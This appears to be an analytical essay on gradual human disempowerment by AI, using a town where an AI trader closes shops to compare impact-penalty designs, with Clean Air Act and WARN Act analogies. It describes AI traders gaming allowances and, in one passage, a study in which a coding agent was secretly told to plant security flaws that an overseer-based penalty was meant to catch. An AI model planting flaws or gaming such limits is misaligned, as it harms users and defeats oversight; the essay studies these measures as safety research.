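Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also can't function without human labor and thought, so they eventually collapse if they neglect people's basic needs. They think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

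In their example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all want to earn a living, and he has money mainly because he does useful work too. If AI systems did all this work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and people's wishes would have less influence on what the economy produced.

People can gradually lose economic options without any AI system seeking power. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take over, so employers have fewer skilled people to hire. A government funded by taxes on AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can then use their growing wealth to influence the rules, which can make them wealthier still.

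In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain prosperous, but their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero while growth figures look excellent. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet their basic needs. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours notes in *Gradual disempowerment* that the first companies and politicians to hand decisions to AI would experience this as success, which would encourage their rivals to do the same.

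If this is right, a count of closures understates the loss in the town. The sellers pay local taxes, sit on the council and can threaten to close their shops in protest. Suppose the council wants to charge the trader for its use of the roads. With 99 independent sellers, the council can risk offending the trader, but with 28 it may depend on the trader for most of its revenue. The later closures would then harm people more than the earlier ones, even though each removes one shop.

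### Would everyone lose influence?

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, doubts the strongest form of the argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, he agrees that people might stop earning wages but points out that some would still own capital. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to these owners. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among easily copied workers might push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever remained.

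He therefore expects power to be concentrated in a few people's hands rather than slip away from everyone. He can't see why the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they all lost control, especially if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that if researchers learn to align AI with human intentions, a world in which everyone loses influence is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that it could be a serious mistake not to hand decisions to an aligned AI that makes them better than people do.

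Davidson also tried to make the best case for the opposing view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, companies gain an advantage by using AI systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People adopt beliefs that justify using them, and those who object use less AI and control a shrinking share of the economy.

Davidson's main reply is that the trader has an owner, who receives its profits, so people as a whole have not lost control of the bread supply. This does little for the town, whose sellers have still lost their livelihoods. He finds the argument he is answering much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose influence while a few owners kept theirs.

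Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out how people would react. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and that society in their account slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people respond to a technology according to how they interpret it, and their responses can slow, redirect or reverse its spread. He expects mere anticipation of very advanced AI could cause an abrupt social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity.

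This is a fair objection to the town's smooth record of one closure a month. After the twentieth closure, residents might organize a boycott or elect a council that limits the trader's hours. But expectations can also speed up a decline. Jedlička mentions the classic case of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will. Similarly, a cobbler who expects the trader to ruin him may close while his shop is still profitable. Residents also have to notice the loss before they can resist it, which is hard when only one shop closes each month.

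### Equal steps bring equal penalties

Mill's condition fails only when buyers have nowhere else to go, and a council can stand up to the trader until it depends on it. Both give a designer reason to treat the sixtieth closure more severely than the first. Some measures can't do this, as a short argument shows:

1. The measure calculates the penalty for an action only from the change that this action makes to people's options.
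2. The first and the sixtieth closure change people's options equally.
3. The penalty for the sixtieth closure is therefore the same as the penalty for the first.

The argument holds whether the measure squares the change, ignores it below some threshold or uses a formula learned from human judgments, because equal inputs still give equal penalties. If human judges see only the town just before and just after each shop closes, and the two changes look alike, they have no basis for rating one closure worse. A random penalty would not help either, because its average would be the same in both cases.

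The same reasoning applies to single sales. If a loaf sold in month 60 changes people's options exactly as much as a loaf sold in month 1, the measure has to penalize both or neither. If it penalizes both, it penalizes ordinary trade. If it penalizes neither, and the trader only sells loaves, the total penalty is still zero when the last shop closes. A measure of this kind therefore can't pass both tests set for the town.

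Equal penalties also have a practical drawback. Suppose each closure brings the town benefits worth 30, mostly through lower prices, and the harm is 1 for the first closure, 2 for the second, and so on up to 60 for the sixtieth.

| Closures by the trader | Total benefit | Total harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 900 | 465 | +435 |
| 60 | 1,800 | 1,830 | −30 |

If every closure earns the trader the same amount, a constant penalty prevents either all 60 closures or none. The town gains nothing if all are prevented and loses 30 if none are, but it would gain 435 if the trader stopped halfway.

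One could object that penalizing every closure equally is correct. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose the same tax on the first automated task as on the last, because in their model each automated task reduces spending by the same amount. A constant penalty is also right for the town if closures harm only the sellers and each seller's livelihood matters equally. But a designer who accepts this has to penalize the first closure as heavily as the sixtieth, and so has to reject Mill's claim that the loser in fair competition is owed nothing.

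Equal penalties can also lead to different behavior. Firms in the layoff model stop partway because each further task is harder to automate, so a constant tax can bring them to the best stopping point. The trader would also stop partway if each closure earned it less than the one before. But each closure is more likely to earn it more, because a seller with fewer rivals can charge more. A penalty too small to prevent the first closure would then fail to prevent the others.

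The second premise is also open to challenge. A customer who can choose among 100 sellers barely notices when one closes, but the same loss matters more when only 29 are left. If the customer's choice is measured as empowerment, the closure in month 1, with 100 sellers, removes about 0.014 bits, and the closure in month 60, with 29, removes about 0.051 bits. The two closures then get different penalties, but only because the measure depends on how many sellers remain. The argument allows for this, because it rules out only measures based on the loss of one shop alone.

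A designer who wants to separate the two closures therefore has to give the measure more information, and there are three kinds that would justify a higher penalty:

- **How much is left.** Losing a shop matters more when customers have few others.
- **What has accumulated.** A trader that has already closed 59 shops differs from one that has just arrived in a town with few sellers, even if both towns now look the same.
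- **What others are doing.** A trader that closes one shop a year makes the same change whether it is alone or one of ten traders doing the same, but in the second case the town loses ten shops a year.

A measure can tell ordinary trade from gradual erosion only if its penalty depends on the information that distinguishes them. For example, the deviation from the inaction baseline includes the trader's 59 earlier closures, but with a linear measure the next closure still adds only 1 to the penalty.

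Month 60 also differs from month 1 in other ways, such as the date. A penalty that rose every month would be higher for the sixtieth closure than for the first. But it would be just as high for a trader that had closed nothing in five years and was about to close its first shop in a town with 88 sellers. The date justifies a higher penalty only if the losses have grown with time.

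## Which designs register accumulated loss without charging for every trade?

A designer can account for accumulated loss by setting a limit and penalizing only the closures past it. The limit can apply to the closures the trader itself causes, the number of sellers left in town, the closures in any 12 months, or the closures that all AI traders cause together.

In the town, the trader closes one shop a month for 60 months while other causes close 12. Each closure past the limit brings a penalty of β. The table shows what happens if the trader keeps closing shops past the limit, and if β is high enough to stop it there. The limits are arbitrary, and a real town would have to choose its own.

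| Limit | First penalty | Closures penalized if the trader carries on | Sellers left after five years if it stops at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 closures by the trader | Month 31 | 30 | 58 |
| At least 70 sellers left | Month 26 | 35 | 63 |
| 15 closures by the trader in any 12 months | Never | 0 | 28 |
| 30 closures by ten traders together | Month 31 | 30 | 58 |

In the last row, the ten traders together close shops at the same pace as the single trader.

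### An allowance for the trader's own closures

Suppose the designers allow the trader 30 closures, measured with the inaction baseline. Let D be the number of shops that are closed now but would be open if the trader had never acted. Then:

excess = max(D − 30, 0)

penalty = β · (excess this month − excess last month)

After 30 months, D is 30 and the trader has incurred no penalty. In month 31 the excess rises from 0 to 1, which brings a penalty of β, and the same happens in each of the next 29 months.

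For the first two and a half years, the trader can sell bread and even put a rival out of business without a penalty, as Mill would have wanted. After that, a sale brings a penalty only if it pushes another shop towards closure. If 2,000 sales ruin a bakery, each accounts for a penalty of β/2,000. Sales to people whose old shops have already closed still bring no penalty.

An allowance can also stop the trader partway, which a constant penalty can't do if every closure earns the trader the same amount. In the earlier example of rising harm, the town did best with 30 closures, so an allowance of 30 and a high β would give the town the full net gain of 435.

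However, the penalties add up to only 30β for 60 closures. A designer could add the missing 30β by backdating the penalty, so that a trader that exceeds the limit is also penalized for its first 30 closures. The penalty in month 31 would then be 31β, and the total would be 60β. This strongly deters a trader that wants to close one more shop, but a trader that plans to close 30 more would face an average penalty of 2β for each of them.

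The allowance depends on a good estimate of how the town would do without the trader. A forecast that exaggerates the decline could keep the measured deviation below 30 for all five years. The allowance also has to cover the owner, not each program. Otherwise, the company could switch off its trader in month 30 and start another, which would get its own allowance of 30 and an inaction baseline that begins with 64 sellers.

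Unrelated closures don't use up the allowance, so the trader has no reason to interfere with a retirement. Once it has passed the limit, however, it has a reason to offset, because reopening a shop recovers β. Ignoring any fall in the excess would remove that incentive, but also any incentive to repair real damage.

The allowance doesn't limit how quickly shops close. A trader that values early profits would close all 30 as soon as it could, leaving their owners little time to find other work.

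### A floor on the number of sellers

Instead of limiting what the trader does, a designer can limit how few sellers it leaves in business. With a floor of 70:

shortfall = max(70 − number of sellers, 0)

penalty = β · (shortfall in the actual town − shortfall in the baseline)

This works even with the stepwise baseline. By the end of month 25, the trader has closed 25 shops and other causes have closed five, so 70 sellers are left. In month 26 there are 69, but there would have been 70 if the trader had skipped that month, so the penalty is β. In month 60 the shortfall is 42 in the actual town and 41 in the baseline, so the penalty is still β. In all, the trader is penalized for 35 closures, but not for the seven unrelated ones in this period, because those also happen in the baseline.

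The designers only have to write down the number 70 and count the open shops. They don't need to know who caused the earlier closures or what the town would be like without the trader. The company also gains nothing by replacing its trader with a new one.

These designs still need forecasts if shops close only after a delay. If every owner can live on savings for six months and the forecast covers that time, the penalties begin in month 25. They begin a month earlier than they would if shops closed immediately, because the forecast includes one more unrelated closure.

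Near the floor, whoever closes the next shop is penalized, regardless of who closed the earlier ones. A trader that arrives when only 70 sellers are left is penalized for the first shop it closes, even if a flood ruined the other 30. It can't win customers from a struggling baker without a penalty, although it has done no earlier harm.

The floor also brings back a mild form of interference. Every unrelated closure before month 26 leaves the trader with one fewer closure it can cause without penalty, so it would gain up to β by keeping an elderly baker from retiring. It would gain as much from each new seller, so it might lend money to a young baker or rent market stalls to people who sell almost nothing, depending on whom the designers count as a seller.

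### Clean air as a test of a fixed limit

The US Clean Air Act contains a similar limit. Where the air is cleaner than national standards require, the Act restricts how much dirtier the air may become. The limits appear in the U.S. Code as "maximum allowable increases over baseline concentrations", and regulators call them increments. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the baseline is an area's pollution level when the first major new source applies for a permit after a set date.

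*Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (Stensvaag, 2006) gives the ordinary increment for nitrogen dioxide, the allowed rise above an area's starting level, as 25 micrograms per cubic meter. An area that started at 10 therefore may not exceed 35, however many factories arrive. Cars, small workshops and changes at older factories also use up the increment, even when they need no permit under this program. Under the U.S. Code, anyone building another large factory must first show that it won't cause or contribute to a breach of the limit, so newcomers bear much of the burden when an area is close to it.

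Stensvaag found that regulators rarely measured the baseline. He searched almost 30 years of official notices and found no local ceilings written down, only the national standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead uses models to estimate how much pollution each source adds. This is like adding up an AI trader's predicted shop closures without counting the shops still open. Stensvaag proposes that the EPA set real ceilings and measure the air against them, so that it would not matter which source caused a breach.

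The increments have seldom been a serious obstacle, so there is little evidence about how well a strict limit would work. Oren (2018), in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration*, found virtually no evidence that they interfered with growth in clean areas. No state had asked for looser limits, which he takes as a sign that new projects easily fit within the existing limits. Emissions had also been falling nationwide since 1970.

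Oren defends the tighter limits around national parks but sees little merit in the others. Even the parks are only partly protected, because much of the threat comes from older plants, distant cities and sources too small to need a permit.

He also notes that strict standards for new power plants once gave owners a reason to keep old, dirty plants running. A floor on the number of sellers could likewise favor an established AI trader, because a later rival would be penalized for the first shop it closed, after the established trader had closed 25 without penalty.

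### A limit on closures in any 12 months

A moving window counts only recent closures. With a limit of 15 in any 12 months:

penalty = β · (closures this month that take the trader's 12-month total above 15)

The trader closes 12 shops a year, so it is never penalized. Counting unrelated closures wouldn't change this, since only two or three occur in any 12 months. If the trader kept up its pace, the last shop would close in month 84 without any penalty.

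This window does not penalize ordinary trade, but it registers none of the accumulated loss. A lower limit would only slow the loss. With a limit of six closures a year, the trader could still close 30 shops in five years and 60 in ten.

A window makes more sense when losses are temporary. If a new shop replaced every closed one within a year, the trader could never leave the town more than 15 shops short. The window should therefore be about as long as the town takes to recover. Since closed shops in this town never reopen, the window would have to cover the trader's whole working life, which would make it an allowance for the trader's total.

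The designers need to keep only a year of records, and a trader is penalized only for its own bursts of closures. But the trader has a reason to space out its closures and to use its allowance before it lapses, for example by closing a shop in December that it would otherwise have closed the following year.

### How employers respond to a 90-day window

US labor law shows how people respond to a time window. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, a mass layoff usually involves at least 50 people who make up at least 33% of the workers at one site. The law adds up smaller layoffs at the same site over 90 days.

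Suppose an employer with 150 workers at a site dismisses 30 in March and 30 in April. Neither group is large enough to require notice, but together they are, so all 60 people should have received it. If the second group leaves in August instead, the employer owes neither group notice. A large employer could dismiss 49 people from the same site every 91 days, or almost 200 a year, without reaching 50 in any 90-day window.

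The U.S. Code counts layoffs within the 90 days together unless the employer shows that they had separate causes and were not an attempt to evade the law. Parker Poe's *WARN Act Does Not Prohibit Employers From Spacing Layoffs* describes a case in which Vanderbilt University dismissed one group in July 2013 and told a second group in September that their jobs would end in November. They stopped work at once but stayed on the payroll until November. An appeals court ruled that they were still employees until then, which put the two layoffs more than 90 days apart, so the university didn't have to count them together. The court confirmed that employers may schedule layoffs to avoid the notice requirement.

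*Cutting Ties Without Cutting Corners* (2026), from the law firm Fox Rothschild, tells employers that counsel may be able to help with "staggering" layoffs to avoid the notice period. But employers don't always spread out layoffs to avoid giving notice. Bloomberg Government's *Layoff Surge Spurs Fresh Push to Update Federal, State WARN Acts* quotes a lawyer who points out that a struggling business may cut jobs over several months without knowing how many it will eventually cut.

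Many employers have also ignored the law. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2003 study by the government's auditors, who matched notices to 717 layoffs and closings. They found another 1,257 that appeared to require notice but had none, so employers had given notice for only about 36% of them all. Courts can order up to 60 days of back pay, but they can't stop a layoff, and the Department of Labor has no power to enforce the law.

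Lawmakers are now trying to strengthen these rules. Law and the Workplace's *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul of WARN* (2026) describes a bill that would lower the threshold for a mass layoff to ten people at a site and lengthen the notice period to 90 days. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) reports that three states require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs. Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), California's new disclosure law leaves the state's layoff thresholds unchanged, so employers can still replace workers with AI in groups too small to require a disclosure.

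International trade law also treats sudden losses differently from slow ones. The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Safeguards lets a country temporarily restrict imports that seriously injure one of its industries. In a 1999 case about Argentine footwear, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the increase in imports must be "recent enough, sudden enough, sharp enough, and significant enough" to cause such injury. Imports that gained a little market share each year might never qualify, even if they eventually took the whole market.

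Safeguards are meant to give an industry time to adjust, and the WARN Act gives workers time to look for other jobs. Both aims justify a focus on sudden change, but neither measure is designed to preserve a minimum number of producers or jobs, which the town needs if its closed shops never reopen.

### An allowance that all AI traders share

Suppose ten AI traders each close six shops in five years, and each has its own allowance of 30. None of them comes close to its limit, so all 60 closures are free. A shared allowance instead compares the town with one that never had any AI traders:

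D = shops closed now that would be open if no AI trader had ever acted

group penalty = β for each closure that takes D above 30

The group's deviation is 60 even if each trader's own deviation is 0. Penalties begin after the first 30 closures and apply to the next 30, just as they do for a single trader with an allowance of 30. Someone other than the traders has to keep the shared total.

The designers then have to decide who pays. Suppose that β is 1 and that closing a shop is worth 0.5 to a trader.

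- **The trader that closes the shop pays 1.** This makes the closure unprofitable, but the designers have to identify the trader responsible. That may be impossible if several traders took the shop's customers.
- **All ten traders split the penalty.** The designers don't have to identify anyone, but each trader pays only 0.1 for a closure it causes, so it goes ahead. Firms in the layoff model ignore most of the spending they destroy for the same reason.
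- **Every trader pays 1.** Closing a shop is again unprofitable. But each trader also pays for its rivals' closures, so it has a reason to interfere with their business.

If the allowance is first come, first served, the shared limit can also speed up the loss, because each trader has a reason to close shops before its rivals use up all 30 free closures. If each trader can close one shop a month, the ten of them would exhaust the allowance in three months instead of 30, and a trader that arrived in month 4 would be charged for its first closure.

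Giving each trader three free closures would end the race. But the designers would have to take back some closures whenever a new trader arrived, and a company could get more closures by registering several copies of its trader.

Clean Air Act permits have the same problem. The EPA adopted a first-come, first-served rule for increments in 1978 but warned that it might not be adequate in the long term. Stensvaag reports that the practice seems to have persisted almost everywhere. In one case, the EPA approved a change that would let a single fiberglass plant use 23.5 of the 30 micrograms available for fine dust. New York's stricter policy barred any project from taking more than 25% of the available annual increment without special clearance. In the town, a similar rule would limit each trader to seven of the 30 free closures. It would take at least five traders to use up the allowance, but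 they would still have a reason to hurry.

Keeping track of the shared total is also hard. In an example from the EPA, a factory has a permit to emit 600 tons of sulfur dioxide a year but emits only 300. When a second factory applies for a permit, regulators may count the first factory's emissions as 300 tons. Stensvaag objects that nothing stops the first factory from returning to 600 tons later.

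The same could happen in the town. Suppose the limit is 30 closures, and five traders each have permission to close six shops but have each closed only three. A registrar who counts actual closures would see 15 used and 15 left, and could give the remaining 15 to new traders. If the old and new traders all used their full permissions, 45 shops would close.

Central records may also be missing. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the EPA lacked complete information on the permits issued to fossil-fuel power plants under the wider program that includes these rules. The National Research Council had recommended in 2006 that the agency keep such records.

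Cumulative-effects assessment is a looser way to account for others' actions. US regulations from 1978 required federal agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, including actions that are minor individually but significant together. The White House council that wrote these regulations withdrew them in 2025, and the Supreme Court ruled that year that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects. Canada's Impact Assessment Act still requires a review of cumulative effects.

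Such an assessment informs a decision but does not limit the total loss. A council that reviewed the ten traders this way would learn that 60 shops were likely to close, but it could still approve each trader on the grounds that six closures are a small part of the total.

### Adjusting the penalty as losses occur

All four limits leave the designer to choose β. Overman and Bayati instead adjust the strength of an AUP-style penalty while the agent works. The penalty is the sum of the differences between several AI overseers' scores for the proposed action and for the cautious default, multiplied by a strength λ. After the agent acts, the system observes the harm as a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and updates λ:

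new λ = old λ + η · (ℓ − α)

Here α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the increase.

Overman and Bayati prove that after n steps:

average loss ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1) / n

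λ_start is the initial strength, and λ_safe is the strength at which the agent always chooses the default. The second term shrinks over time, so the long-run average is at most α. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces, but it requires a default that does no harm.

In a test of the method on 300 coding tasks, a coding agent wrote three solutions to each task. In about half of the tasks, it was secretly told to plant a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Without a penalty, the system delivered flawed code in 55% of tasks. With α at 5% and 10%, the rates were 5.0% and 9.7%. The share of tasks solved fell from 29% to 14.3% and 15.3%, compared with 12% when the system always chose the default.

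Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP at a fixed λ, in a grid world where the animals the agent could harm were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both methods caused harm in roughly 23% of steps. Their method earned more reward, 70 versus 62, because it lowered the penalty when there were fewer animals to harm.

A target rate doesn't limit the accumulated loss in the town. Suppose closing a shop is worth 0.5 to the trader, the penalty for it is λ, and the loss is 1 in any month when the trader closes a shop. The designer sets α to 0.2 and η to 0.1, and starts λ at 0. The trader closes a shop in each of the first seven months, which raises λ to 0.56. It then waits until λ is below 0.5, closes another shop in month 12, and closes one every five months after that.

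After five years the trader has closed 17 shops, within the 18 that the guarantee allows. It keeps closing shops, and together with the unrelated closures, this empties the town in month 237. By then the trader has closed 53 shops, and its average loss of about 0.22 is still within the guarantee.

Treating each sale as a step can hide the loss altogether, because λ never rises if each sale's expected loss is below α. The same problem arose with a tolerance.

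If α is set to 0, λ instead rises with every closure and never falls, so it records the accumulated loss even if each month's loss comes from a stepwise comparison. With η at 1/60, the trader's penalty is 0 for the first closure, 1/60 for the second, 2/60 for the third, and so on. The trader stops after 30 closures, when λ reaches 0.5. The result is the same as with an allowance of 30, except that the penalty rises gradually.

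This limit depends on how much the trader gains from each closure. Closures may well become more profitable as rivals disappear, and if each were worth 1 instead of 0.5, the trader would close 60 shops before stopping. Delayed feedback also loosens the limit. Overman and Bayati prove that feedback up to six steps late can add at most six to the total loss. If shops took six months to fail, the trader would close 36 before stopping.

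A target above 0 suits a town that recovers. If a new shop opened every five months, an α of 0.2 would match the rate of recovery. With the original η of 0.1, the guarantee would limit closures caused by the trader to at most six more than the number of new shops, however long the trader ran.
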